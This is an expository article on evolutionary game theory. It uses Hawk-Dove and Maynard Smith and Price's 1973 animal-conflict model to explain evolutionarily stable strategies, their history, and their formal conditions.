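# Evolutionary game theory: replacing the deliberating player with a population of strategies

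## What changes when a game has no deliberating players?

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviors spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on what everybody else is doing. Biologists developed it in the 1970s, at first to explain how animals fight, and economists and philosophers have since used it to study bargaining, conventions and social norms. It takes most of its vocabulary from classical game theory, which studies how rational people act when the outcome also depends on what others do, but it leaves out the rational people. In the words of the teaching text *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*, "the notion of player is displaced by that of strategy".

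It is easier to see what that involves with a game that still has its players in it.

### A game with two people in it

*Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) uses the textbook definition of a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Game theorists usually write these preferences as numbers, called payoffs. A strategy is a plan for playing the game, and in a game with a single move it is just one of the actions.

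The example throughout is Hawk-Dove, a simplified version of a game that the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price published in 1973. Two contestants compete for a resource worth V = 4. A contestant who plays Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until either is injured or the opponent retreats. One who plays Dove makes a show of fighting but retreats if attacked. An injury reduces a contestant's payoff by C = 10.

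| Payoff to the strategy on the left | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

Two Hawks always fight, and each is equally likely to gain 4 or lose 10, so the −3 is an average. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the prize without injury, and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves average 2 each, whether they share the prize or decide the contest by a harmless display that either is equally likely to win.

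A best reply is the strategy that earns a player the most against the other player's strategy. Here the best reply to Hawk is Dove (0 is better than −3) and the best reply to Dove is Hawk (4 is better than 2). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. The equilibrium is strict if any player who does so would earn less.

Hawk-Dove has two strict equilibria in pure strategies, meaning that neither player randomizes. In one, the first player plays Hawk and the second plays Dove, and in the other they swap roles. Switching would reduce the Hawk's payoff from 4 to 2 and the Dove's from 0 to −3. The game has no equilibrium in which both players use the same pure strategy, since either of two Hawks would do better as a Dove and either of two Doves would do better as a Hawk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary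 Game Theory* (2002) is therefore wrong to state that the game has no equilibria in pure strategies. Weibull's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (1995) sets out the two asymmetric ones.

There is a third equilibrium, and it is symmetric, but it needs a mixed strategy: one that assigns probabilities to several pure strategies. Suppose the other player plays Hawk with probability p. Then Hawk earns −3p + 4(1 − p), which is 4 − 7p, and Dove earns 2(1 − p), or 2 − 2p. The two are equal when p = 0.4, and each is then worth 1.2. If both players choose Hawk with probability 0.4, neither can gain by doing anything else. (In general the probability is V/C, so long as the injury costs more than the prize is worth.)

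This third equilibrium is an odd one to recommend to a player. Against an opponent who plays the 0.4 mix, Hawk, Dove and any mixture of the two all earn 1.2, so the player has no particular reason to stick to 0.4. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, note that mixed equilibria are potentially unstable because they allow so many equally good replies.

### What the players have to know

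Classical theory relies on two assumptions to explain why real players would end up at an equilibrium. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, names them maximization and consistency, and calls both heroic. Maximization means that each player clearly understands the situation and picks the best strategy available. Consistency means that each player correctly expects what the others will do.

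Maximizing is already demanding for players. Once they can randomize, ranking the outcomes is not enough. They need settled preferences over every possible lottery among outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are uncountably many of these. Mailath worries less about computation than about concepts, since people in most situations don't know that they are playing a game. They have a rough idea of who else is involved and what might happen, and they rely on rules of thumb.

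Consistency is the harder assumption to defend, and Mailath gives an example in which it fails on its own. Each member of a team chooses high or low effort, and the lowest effort determines the output. If everyone chooses high effort, each earns 5. Anyone who chooses low effort earns 3 whatever the others do, and anyone who chooses high effort while a colleague chooses low earns 0. Bruce chooses high effort because he expects it from the others, while Sheila expects low effort and so chooses low. Both have chosen the best reply to what they expect, so both are maximizing, but Bruce earns 0 and their choices are not an equilibrium. Only the assumption that expectations are correct rules this out.

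Players might have correct expectations because they know enough about each other. Brandenburger and Aumann (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, proved that if both players in a two-player game know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know what the other expects them to do, their expectations form a Nash equilibrium. Mailath doubts that this helps much, because assuming that players know one another's expectations is not much better than assuming the equilibrium outright. He also considers agreements made beforehand and "obvious" ways to play, finds gaps in each, and settles on learning as the least problematic justification.

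In his textbook, Osborne also asks the reader to imagine, for each role in the game, a large population of people who might fill it. Randomly chosen members play each round, so a player learns how opponents typically behave without getting to know any one opponent. These people still have beliefs and choose the best action. The next step is to keep the population and see how much of this reasoning can be removed.

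### Taking the players out

In a population model, "player 1" is a role filled by a randomly drawn individual. The population is what persists from one round to the next, and it is what the theory describes.

Individuals no longer choose their strategies. Weibull describes them as "pre-programmed" to some behaviour. A stag plays Hawk because that is one of its traits, like the length of its legs, and not because it compared Hawk with Dove. Maynard Smith defined a strategy as a behavioural phenotype (an observable trait), and the London Review of Books' *Evolution and Theory of Games* quotes his gloss: "a specification of what an animal will do in any situation". A strategy can therefore be quite elaborate. "Attack smaller rivals and run from larger ones" is one strategy, and an animal can have it without having devised it. In biology offspring inherit their strategies from their parents,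 while in social models people pick them up by imitation or teaching.

When nobody is choosing, payoffs can no longer represent utility, so they need a new meaning. In biology they measure fitness, roughly the expected number of surviving offspring. Payoffs in Osborne's basic definition only rank outcomes, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 0, −2 can describe the same player equally well. Fitness, by contrast, is a quantity that affects reproduction, and a strategy that earns 4 leaves more copies of itself than one that earns 2. Modellers add payoffs to a base fitness that every animal would have had without the encounter, so a payoff of −3 means 3 less than that base. In social models the payoff is some measure of success, such as profit, that leads other people to copy the behaviour. The right measure is much less obvious than in biology, and each model has to specify its own.

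Last, the plan becomes a frequency. The 0.4 that was one player's probability of playing Hawk can instead be the share of a population that always plays Hawk, while the other 60% always play Dove. Anyone who meets a random member of that population faces the same odds as against a single opponent who randomizes. The list of shares is called the population state, and mathematically it is the same object as a mixed strategy. John Nash had already seen this in his 1950 dissertation. Kuhn and colleagues quote a passage from it in which participants are drawn from large populations and need neither know the structure of the game nor be capable of complex reasoning. They do have to gather evidence about which strategies do well, and then use the best ones.

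In the biological games that Taylor and Jonker (1978) analysed, players don't need to reason at all. Successful strategies have higher reproductive rates, so they take part more often in later rounds. Imitators fall between these players and deliberating ones because, as Mailath puts it, they need to know what was successful but not why.

They also need to be rather naive, in two ways that Mailath describes. They don't consider that their actions now may affect how others play later, and they mostly ignore the possibility that everyone else is adjusting too. This is reasonable in a population of thousands, where one person's behaviour has little effect on the others, but not very plausible among five people who keep meeting. Mailath accepts that this kind of model doesn't suit small groups.

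### Success that depends on who else is around

How well a strategy does depends on who meets whom. Modellers usually assume random matching in a very large population, so the chance of meeting a Hawk equals the share of Hawks. The earlier calculations then stay the same, except that the share of Hawks replaces the probability p.

| Share of Hawks | A Hawk earns on average | A Dove earns on average |
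|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Almost all | −3 | 0 |

So there is no answer to the question of whether Hawk is a good strategy until someone says how many Hawks there are. This is frequency dependence. A lone Hawk among Doves earns twice what they do, and its kind multiplies. A lone Dove among Hawks never wins anything, but it never gets hurt either, and 0 is better than −3. Below 40% Hawks gain ground and above 40% they lose it, so the population moves toward the same 0.4 that two deliberating players would need for their symmetric equilibrium. None of the animals is aiming at it. (Whether a population at such a point can resist a newcomer with some other strategy calls for a formal test, which comes later.)

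The animals average 1.2 each at 40% Hawks, less than the 2 they would average in an all-Dove population. Hawk-Dove produces a good deal of restraint without animals acting for the good of the species, the motive biologists had sometimes used to explain restrained fighting. It also produces more injuries than would be best for the species.

The two asymmetric equilibria disappear because a single population has no first and second player. Osborne illustrates this with two pedestrians who meet on a pavement. An observer may label them 1 and 2, but they are in the same position and the labels make no difference to either. A single population therefore could not settle into "player 1 plays Hawk and player 2 plays Dove", although two separate populations, one for each role, could.

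The same model applies outside animal contests. Mailath uses it for traders who bargain over gains worth 4. Two cautious traders split the gains evenly, a bold trader takes 3 from a cautious one, and two bold traders fail to agree and get nothing. Bold traders do well while they are rare, and the population settles at half bold and half cautious. Christian Hilbe's lecture notes, *Introduction to Game Theory*, include a small simulation of imitation in Hawk-Dove, with a prize V of 2 and an injury cost C of 3. It starts with 20 Hawks among 200 individuals. At each step, one random individual compares its expected payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy if that payoff is higher. The share of Hawks rises from a tenth to about two thirds, the equilibrium value V/C, within 1,000 steps.

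Evolutionary game theory is unnecessary when an individual's success doesn't depend on what others do. Riechert and Hammerstein advise ecologists to use ordinary optimization in those cases, and evolutionary games only when individuals affect one another's performance.

### What the modeller still decides

Selection determines each strategy's share of the population, but the modeller supplies the inputs, including the list of strategies. Hawk-Dove has two strategies, and a third, such as "fight back only if attacked", will never appear in a population that starts with those two unless the modeller adds it.

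The outcome also depends on the payoffs. With an injury cost of 5 instead of 10, the population would settle at 80% Hawks. With a cost below 4, Hawk would be the better strategy against both Hawks and Doves, and the Doves would disappear. Hawk-Dove keeps the payoffs fixed as the population changes, although in nature animals' behavior can alter what there is to fight over (games with changing payoffs come up later).

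The outcome also depends on the matching rule. Random matching is itself an assumption, though it is easy to overlook. If Hawks met only Hawks and Doves met only Doves, a Hawk would always earn −3 and a Dove 2, and Doves would take over completely. Under random matching, the same payoffs gave 40% Hawks. Less extreme rules matter as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Martin Nowak and Robert May on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the other player does. Under random matching, defectors drive out cooperators. Nowak and May put the individuals on a square grid and had them play only with their neighbours, and for some payoffs the two types coexisted.

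## How did game theory reach biology and return to economics?

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), in which the players are people who reason. Biologists took almost thirty years to find a good use for the theory, partly because it was unclear who the players would be in biology.

### Who plays?

The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher made an argument of this kind in 1930, before the book existed, to explain why so many species have about as many males as females. Every animal has one father and one mother. If a population has 10 males and 20 females, and each female has two young, the 40 young share 10 fathers, so a male averages four offspring and a female two. A parent then gets twice as many grandchildren from a son as from a daughter, and a tendency to produce sons spreads until males are no longer scarce.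 If females are scarce, a tendency to produce daughters spreads instead, so the population settles at an even ratio (assuming that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise). Piel (2019) points out in *John Maynard Smith and the Fact(s) of Evolution*, a thesis drawn from Maynard Smith's papers, that the argument also counted early against explanations based on the good of the group, since a species could usually manage with far fewer males.

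In 1958, Fisher turned to game theory itself, with whole species as the players. In 1961, the population geneticist Richard Lewontin similarly described a game between a population and nature. Because nature is unpredictable, he supposed that the population picks the strategy whose worst outcome is least bad. By this rule, a plant that sets three seeds in any weather would beat one that sets ten in wet years and none in dry ones. Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, points out that both attempts lacked competition inside the population, and with it frequency dependence. Nature is also an odd opponent in Lewontin's game, since it gains nothing when the population loses.

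In 1967, W. D. Hamilton analyzed a contest among members of the same population. His paper on "extraordinary" sex ratios dealt with cases in which the young mate close to where they hatch, as when two parasitic insects lay their eggs in the same host. Brothers then compete for the same few females, so extra sons are partly wasted. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, writes the payoff as a count of grandchildren. If sons make up a share r of a mother's brood and males make up a share r′ of all the local young, she gets 1 − r through her daughters and r(1 − r′)/r′ through her sons.

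If two unrelated mothers share a host and sons make up half of each one's offspring, each has a fitness of 1. If one of them cuts her share of sons to a quarter, her fitness rises to about 1.17, so the lower ratio spreads. Once both are at a quarter, each has a fitness of 1.5, and a mother who goes back to a half gets only 1.33. Hamilton called a ratio like this "unbeatable" because no individual can do better with another ratio when everyone else uses it.

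He didn't apply the idea to fighting. In 1971 he explained restrained combat by kinship between the contestants, but contestants are often unrelated. A psychiatric writer, John Price, had already come closer in a 1969 paper on depression. He argued that animals that never yield win every ritual fight against those that do, but may kill each other when they meet, so yielding is an advantage when few others yield. Frank quotes the passage and leaves open whether John Price or the unrelated George Price had the idea first.

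### The antlers manuscript

George Price, a chemist by training, left an engineering job at IBM at 44 and moved to London in 1967 to work on evolution. He wrote to Hamilton for copies of his 1964 papers on social behaviour, but Hamilton had none left and sent his paper on sex ratios instead. Price had read von Neumann and Morgenstern for another project, and began to think of animal fights as games.

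Price sent *Nature* a manuscript called "Antlers, intraspecific combat, and altruism" in August 1968, according to Harman's *Birth of the first ESS* (2011). (Sigmund dates this to 1970, but Price reported that the journal had accepted it in February 1969, subject to cuts.) Antlers take a lot of resources to grow and are poor weapons against another deer with antlers, because the branches catch on each other. Price thought they had evolved for limited combat. According to Piel, he simulated rounds of fighting between males and their later chances of mating, then added a deviant that always escalated to see whether selection would work against it.

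*Nature* asked Maynard Smith to referee the paper. In Web of Stories' *My first encounters with game theory, courtesy of George Price*, an interview recorded in 1997, he recalled telling the editors that it was very interesting but, at 50 pages, much too long. He also remembered the argument as purely verbal, which isn't quite right because Price had simulated deer, although the manuscript contained no payoff table. Price wanted to add a better computer simulation before resubmitting, but he couldn't make it work and moved on to other things.

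Maynard Smith spent three months in Chicago in 1970 learning some game theory. He found von Neumann and Morgenstern incomprehensible, so he read the first chapter of an easier book and took the payoff table from it. He dropped classical theory's assumption of a reasonable opponent because an animal, he says in Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, is "probably as thick as two planks". He looked instead for a strategy that, once nearly everyone uses it, does better than any rare alternative, and called it an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). When he wanted to cite Price's paper, he searched the indexes of *Nature* and discovered that it had never appeared. The journal gave him an address for Price in London. Maynard Smith thought he had gone there in person, but Price remembered receiving a letter.

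Maynard Smith introduced the term ESS in a 1972 essay he wrote alone, crediting Price with the idea. The two then wrote a joint paper. In Web of Stories' *Publishing a paper with George Price*, Maynard Smith claimed the definition and the use of game theory as his own, and thought he would just have cited Price if "Antlers" had been in print. He acknowledged his debt to Hamilton later, in a 1977 letter to him. He wrote that the unbeatable strategy was basically the same idea and that he had read Hamilton's 1967 paper and must have absorbed it without noticing, but that he himself still deserved credit for seeing how general the idea was.

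### The 1973 paper

*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) begins with animal fights that seem surprisingly restrained. In many snake species, males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer crash their antlers together but don't strike an opponent that turns its unprotected side. The Arabian oryx's horns point so far backwards that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. Winners gain mates and territory, so one might expect selection to favour the most damaging weapons and tactics.

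The accepted explanation for restraint in animal fights was that unrestrained fighting would injure too many animals and endanger the species. But selection between whole groups is effective only in rather special circumstances. Within a restrained group, an animal that fights without restraint wins more and leaves more young, even if the species later suffers. Maynard Smith and Price therefore used a computer to test whether restraint could, even in theory, benefit the individual.

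In their model two animals take turns. At each turn an animal makes a conventional move, makes a dangerous one, or retreats. Each dangerous move has a 0.10 chance of seriously injuring the opponent, who then retreats. Winning is worth +60 and serious injury −100. A dangerous move that fails to injure still costs its target 2, and an uninjured animal gets up to +20 for the time and energy that a short contest saves. The animals are equally strong and differ only in strategy:

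- Mouse never makes a dangerous move and runs from one at once.
- Hawk behaves as in Hawk-Dove and makes only dangerous moves.
- Bully attacks an opponent that is behaving conventionally, backs down to conventional moves when the opponent hits back, and retreats from a second dangerous move.
- Retaliator fights conventionally but answers a dangerous move with another.
- Prober-Retaliator is similar, except that it makes an unprovoked dangerous move 5% of the time and keeps going if the opponent doesn't hit back.

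(Mouse is the Dove of later versions. Price had suggested "Dove" himself, but after a religious conversion he objected to it because of its Christian meaning.)

Five strategies make fifteen possible pairings, and the computer ran 2,000 contests of each. Each row below gives the average payoffs that the five strategies earn against one kind of opponent:

| Opponent | Mouse earns | Hawk earns | Bully earns | Retaliator earns | Prober-Retaliator earns |
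|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

In a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, every animal's usual opponent is a Hawk, so only the second row of the table matters. A Hawk there averages −19.5. It wins 60 half the time and loses 100 the other half, which averages −20, and scratches and saved time account for the difference. A Mouse earns 19.5 without winning anything, because it leaves early and collects nearly the whole bonus for a short contest. Bully earns 4.9. Mouse and Bully would both spread, so a population of Hawks can't last, even though a Hawk earns 80 from every Mouse it meets.

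In the Retaliator row, no strategy scores higher than Retaliator's own 29.0, though Mouse equals it, and whether a tie is enough depends on the formal test. Prober-Retaliator narrowly fails because it earns 21.9 against itself, while Retaliator earns 23.1 against it. Maynard Smith and Price expected a population made up mostly of Retaliators and Prober-Retaliators, with the balance depending on the number of Mice. A Prober-Retaliator earns 27.7 more than a Retaliator from each Mouse it meets and 2.1 less from each Retaliator, so the gain outweighs the loss once Mice exceed about 7% of the population. Real populations would always contain some Mice, because young, old and sick animals behave like Mice whatever their genes.

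Restraint wins in this model because attackers risk retaliation and because an animal that retreats unhurt can still mate another day. If either condition is missing, Hawk wins. If a single dangerous move injured the opponent 90% of the time, whoever struck first would usually win before the other could retaliate. If retreating unhurt lowered an animal's payoff by 100, as much as an injury does, it would gain nothing by retreating to avoid injury. This would be true of an animal whose whole reproductive success depended on one fight. An injury penalty of 500, which might suit a long-lived species with many chances to mate, would favour caution even more strongly.

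The numbers were invented, and no one had measured them in a snake or a deer. Maynard Smith and Price state that moderate changes leave the result intact, but they print a table for only one set of values. The programming was also less tidy than the paper suggests. Piel found that Price's earlier program had produced either no escalation, a single round of it, or fights that never calmed down. On the printouts from 1972, Maynard Smith noted oddities, such as one contestant always running out of motivation first. Piel observes that the two men judged that the program worked when it gave the results they expected. That would be a serious weakness in evidence about real animals, but it matters less for a claim about what is possible, particularly as a reader can work out several of the payoffs from the rules. The paper did establish that restrained fighting doesn't require selection for the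 good of the species.

The paper also analyses contests of endurance, in which neither side can injure the other. Maynard Smith returned to "Dove" in a solo paper in 1974. Two years later, Richard Dawkins devoted an enthusiastic chapter of *The Selfish Gene* to the ESS. Sigmund recounts in *The Emergence of Evolutionary Stability* that this made the idea famous almost at once.

### The pages Nash left out

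Maynard Smith hadn't heard of the Nash equilibrium until about 1975, when his graduate student Peter Hammerstein, an economist, asked why he never cited Nash. Neither man probably knew how close Nash had come to a population theory, because the relevant pages were still unpublished.

In the closing pages of his 27-page thesis of 1950, Nash gave a "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium, in which large populations play the game and their members needn't reason. He assumed that a population fills each role in the game and that every pure strategy has a stable frequency in its population. The participants are drawn at random and don't collude, so the chance of any combination of strategies is the product of their frequencies. They learn what each of their strategies earns on average against these odds, and they use only those that earn the most. The average behaviour of each population is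 then a mixed strategy made up entirely of best replies to the others, so the populations together are at a Nash equilibrium.

The argument shows what a population must look like once its strategy frequencies are stable, but not whether they would ever become stable. Later work on dynamics took up that question. Nash expected only an approximate equilibrium in practice, since information is imperfect and frequencies drift.

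Nash dropped the section when he published the thesis as an article in 1951, and Kuhn and colleagues note that the interpretation appears in none of his other publications. The historian of economics Nicola Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, thinks the omission hurt the concept's reception. Economists of the 1950s wanted to know how people arrive at an equilibrium, but the article gave them only a definition and an existence proof. Nash's first paper on the concept was cited only 63 times between 1966 and 1983. The game theorist Ken Binmore thought that printing the interpretation would have hurt the concept's chances, because mass action resembled an old model that economists already disliked, in which two competing firms adjust to each other short-sightedly. Giocoli has good evidence that economists cared about adjustment, but it can't show that they would have accepted Nash's account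 of it, and he admits that one can only guess.

### Back to economics

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, did much to interest social scientists in the evolutionary approach. Around 1980 he invited specialists to submit computer programs to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned 0. Fourteen submitted programs and one that moved at random played each other in games of 200 rounds. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and Tit for Tat won again.

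He then treated the entries as a population, in which each program's share of the next generation depended on its score in the previous one. Some programs that relied on exploiting weak opponents spread at first, then collapsed as those opponents disappeared. Tit for Tat ended up the most common. It behaves much like Retaliator and can never outscore its opponent in a match. It won by doing fairly well against almost every program, so its success depended on which programs other people had submitted.

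Economists had a more technical reason to look again. Many games have several Nash equilibria, and some of these are hard to believe. Suppose a firm threatens a ruinous price war against any newcomer, and newcomers stay away. Nobody gains by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, yet the firm would be foolish to carry out the threat. Reinhard Selten proposed stricter definitions to exclude such cases. One of them, trembling-hand perfection, requires roughly that strategies remain best replies when everyone occasionally makes small mistakes. Other theorists added refinements based on different ideas of what perfect rationality requires. In his foreword to Weibull's textbook, Binmore complained that there were eventually so many refinements that almost any equilibrium could be justified by one of them.

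In the 1990s many economists stopped trying to make the player more perfectly rational and began asking where a population of ordinary, short-sighted players would end up. Models from 1993 added rare random errors to predict which of several equilibria the population would reach. Interest in Nash's idea of mass action also revived. Two speakers discussed it at the Nobel seminar in 1994, when Nash shared the economics prize with Harsanyi and Selten, and his omitted section on it was published in 1996.

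In the preface to *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982), Maynard Smith found it paradoxical that a theory designed for economic behaviour was easier to apply to biology, and gave two reasons. The first was that game theory needs a single scale on which to compare very different outcomes, such as money, the risk of death and a clear conscience. For people that scale is utility, which he considered rather artificial, whereas for animals it is fitness. The second reason, which he considered more important, was that there are good grounds for expecting populations to evolve towards stable states and fewer for expecting people to be rational. He later wrote that "natural selection replaces reason" (*Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, 1989).

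Economists could use only part of the second advantage. Firms and shoppers don't breed, so a model of them needs some other process that makes successful behaviour more common. That process could be copying a neighbour, learning from one's own mistakes or going bankrupt, and these don't all produce the same outcome.

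## When can a strategy resist invasion?

Even if nearly everyone in a population uses the same strategy, a few individuals with a different one will eventually appear, through mutation in biology or experiment in social models. The common strategy is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if it keeps them from spreading. The formal test needs only a payoff table.

### The definition

Write u(x, y) for the payoff to strategy x against strategy y. Then x is an ESS if, for every other strategy y, one of these holds:

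- u(x, x) > u(y, x)
- u(x, x) = u(y, x) and u(x, y) > u(y, y)

While mutants are rare, almost every opponent uses x, so a strategy's success depends mainly on how well it does against x. The first line excludes mutants that do better against x than x itself does. If a mutant does exactly as well, the result depends on the occasional encounters with other mutants, so the second line requires x to do better against the mutant than the mutant does against its own kind. Maynard Smith and Price included this second condition because a mutant that ties can become more common by chance, until mutants meet one another regularly.

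A small game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why a tie-breaker is needed. Two individuals earn 2 each if both use strategy A, and 1 each otherwise. "Everyone uses B" is a Nash equilibrium, since an individual who switches alone to A still earns 1. But B is not an ESS, because a few A-users would earn the same as B-users when they meet B-users, and more when they meet each other.

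Every ESS x is a Nash equilibrium strategy, because no mutant can earn more against x than x earns against itself. Some Nash equilibrium strategies, such as B, are not ESSs. A strategy that forms a strict equilibrium with itself is always an ESS, because every mutant earns less against it than it earns against itself.

In Hawk-Dove (with V = 4 and C = 10), neither pure strategy resists invasion, since each can invade a population of the other. The mixed strategy that plays Hawk with probability 0.4 does. Hawk and Dove both earn 1.2 against it, so every mutant does as well against the mixture as the mixture does against itself. The mixture therefore resists invasion only if it earns more against a mutant than the mutant earns against itself. Against a mutant that plays Hawk with probability q, the mixture earns 2.8 − 4q, while the mutant earns 2 − 5q² against itself. The difference is 5(0.4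 − q)², which is positive unless q is 0.4. Mutants that play Hawk more often than the mixture injure one another too often, and those that play it less often leave prizes for the mixture to take.

### Retaliator fails its own test

The 1973 paper declared Retaliator an ESS because no other strategy does better against it, "though Mouse does equally well". But Retaliator fails the tie-breaker stated one page later, which requires it to do better against Mouse than Mouse does against itself. Retaliator and Mouse each earn 29.0 against either type. The tie follows from the strategies' rules rather than from an accident of the simulation. Neither type ever makes the first dangerous move, so when they meet only each other they behave identically and selection favors neither.

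Retaliator has a weaker property that Maynard Smith later called neutral stability, which means that no rare mutant does better, though some may do equally well. In a population of Retaliators, the share of Mice can drift. Prober-Retaliators can invade once Mice exceed about 7% of the population, and in the same table the thresholds are about 25% for Bullies and 48% for Hawks. Other rare types can also push the share of Mice up or down, because a Retaliator earns 37.6 more than a Mouse from each Bully it meets but 41.8 less from each Hawk.

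Gale and Eaves published a different correction in 1975. They found another ESS for the same five strategies, a mixture of Hawk and Bully, as *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) reports. The table's payoffs give a mixture of about 58% Hawk and 42% Bully, with each earning 20.4. Against this mixture a Mouse earns 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4, so none of them can invade. Maynard Smith and Parker accepted the point but still counted retaliation as an ESS, so they left the tie with Mouse uncorrected. By the strict definition, the mixture is the only ESS in the table.

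This is awkward for a paper about restraint, since that population is violent and its members earn less than the 29.0 earned in a peaceful one. The central argument still holds, because a rare Hawk among Retaliators earns −18.1 while they earn 29.0, so individual selection can keep all-out fighters from invading. But the table doesn't support the stronger idea that selection will lead to restraint from any starting point. Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that the outcome depends on how the ancestral species behaved, and compared this to ostriches, antelopes and kangaroos, which evolved different ways of moving fast over open plains.

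### How many mutants are too many?

An ESS resists each mutant that is rare enough, but the definition allows a different threshold for each mutant. There are infinitely many mixed strategies, so the thresholds might shrink towards zero, and no single positive threshold would then work against every mutant. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund proved in 1979 that in a game with finitely many pure strategies, every ESS has a uniform invasion barrier, meaning a single share of the population, greater than zero, below which any one kind of mutant does worse than the incumbents.

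Weibull gives a fairly intuitive proof. A mutant that behaves almost like x is a mixture of x and a mutant that behaves less like x, so it needs a larger share of the population to have the same effect. It is therefore enough to check the mutants that leave out at least one of the pure strategies x uses. These mutants form a closed and bounded set, and their thresholds are all above zero and vary continuously, so there is a smallest threshold, and it is also above zero.

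In the earlier team-effort game with teams of two, high effort earns 5 if the partner also chooses high and 0 otherwise, while low effort always earns 3. In a high-effort population with a share ε of low-effort mutants, high effort earns 5(1 − ε) on average, which is more than 3 as long as ε is below 40%. High effort is therefore an ESS with a barrier of 40%. Low effort is also an ESS, with a barrier of 60%, so a population can be stable even though everyone would earn more if they all switched to high effort.

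The same authors proved that an ESS can also be described as locally superior: it earns more against any sufficiently similar strategy than that strategy earns against itself. Suppose a small share ε of the population uses a mutant strategy z and everyone else uses x. A random opponent then behaves like the average strategy w = (1 − ε)x + εz, which is close to x. Since w is an average of x and z, x earns more than z against w, and so resists the mutants, exactly when x earns more against w than w earns against itself. The uniform barrier guarantees that this holds for all strategies close enough to x, whichever mutant z they contain.

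In the effort game, high effort is superior to any strategy that chooses low effort less than 40% of the time, the same figure as the barrier. In Hawk-Dove, the 0.4 mixture is superior to every other strategy, so no single kind of mutant can outperform it, whatever the mutant's share of the population.

### Games with no ESS

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players can randomize, but some have no ESS. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the only equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. This strategy earns an average of 0 against any opponent. A mutant that always plays Rock also averages 0 against it, and earns 0 against another Rock player. The equilibrium strategy therefore does no better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself, so it fails the tie-breaker and is not an ESS.

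Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, included an appendix by John Haigh on when an ESS exists. Leaving aside games with tied payoffs, every game with two pure strategies has an ESS, but a game with three may have none. A computer simulation of one such game cycled without settling. Maynard Smith added that every game he and his colleagues had thought of as a model of a real biological process had at least one ESS.

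A game can lack an ESS simply because its best strategies tie. Suppose strategies 1 and 2 earn a payoff of 1 against every opponent, and strategies 3 and 4 earn a half. Neither 1 nor 2 is an ESS, because each ties with the other in every comparison. Still, it seems wrong to call a population of 1 and 2 unstable, since selection removes 3 and 4 whenever they appear and only the balance between 1 and 2 drifts.

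Thomas introduced evolutionarily stable sets in 1985 for cases like this. Such a set must include its own boundary, and each strategy in it must do at least as well against any nearby strategy as the nearby strategy does against itself. If the nearby strategy is outside the set, the strategy in the set must do strictly better. In the example, all the mixtures of 1 and 2 together form such a set. A single strategy forms one exactly when it is an ESS.

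No evolutionarily stable set contains Retaliator. Such a set would have to include a mixture of Retaliator and a little Mouse, because that mixture ties with Retaliator. It would then have to include a mixture with slightly more Mouse, and so on up to pure Mouse, which Hawks invade easily. Rock-Paper-Scissors has no evolutionarily stable set.

### Owners and latecomers

So far both contestants have been in the same position, but in many real contests one animal was there first. Maynard Smith and Parker asked what happens if both animals can recognise this, even when being first makes an animal no stronger and the prize no more valuable to it. They doubted that any real difference is completely irrelevant, but if an irrelevant one can settle contests, a slightly relevant one can too. Maynard Smith had already shown in 1974 that a label alone could settle a contest of waiting.

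A strategy now has to specify what to do in each role. One possibility is to play Hawk as the owner and Dove as the latecomer, a rule that biologists call Bourgeois. Suppose a population uses it and each animal is the owner half the time. With the usual payoffs, these are the results for Bourgeois and four possible mutants:

| Strategy in a Bourgeois population | Earns as owner | Earns as latecomer | Average |
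|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always Dove | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hawk with probability 0.4 | 2.8 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Always Hawk | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Dove as owner, Hawk as latecomer | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |

Bourgeois does strictly better than all of them, so no tie-breaker is needed. The 0.4 mixture is no longer an ESS once animals notice who arrived first, because Bourgeois can invade it. A Bourgeois mutant in a population that plays the mixture earns 1.2, like everyone else, but two Bourgeois animals average 2 when they meet, while the mixture earns only 0.8 against Bourgeois.

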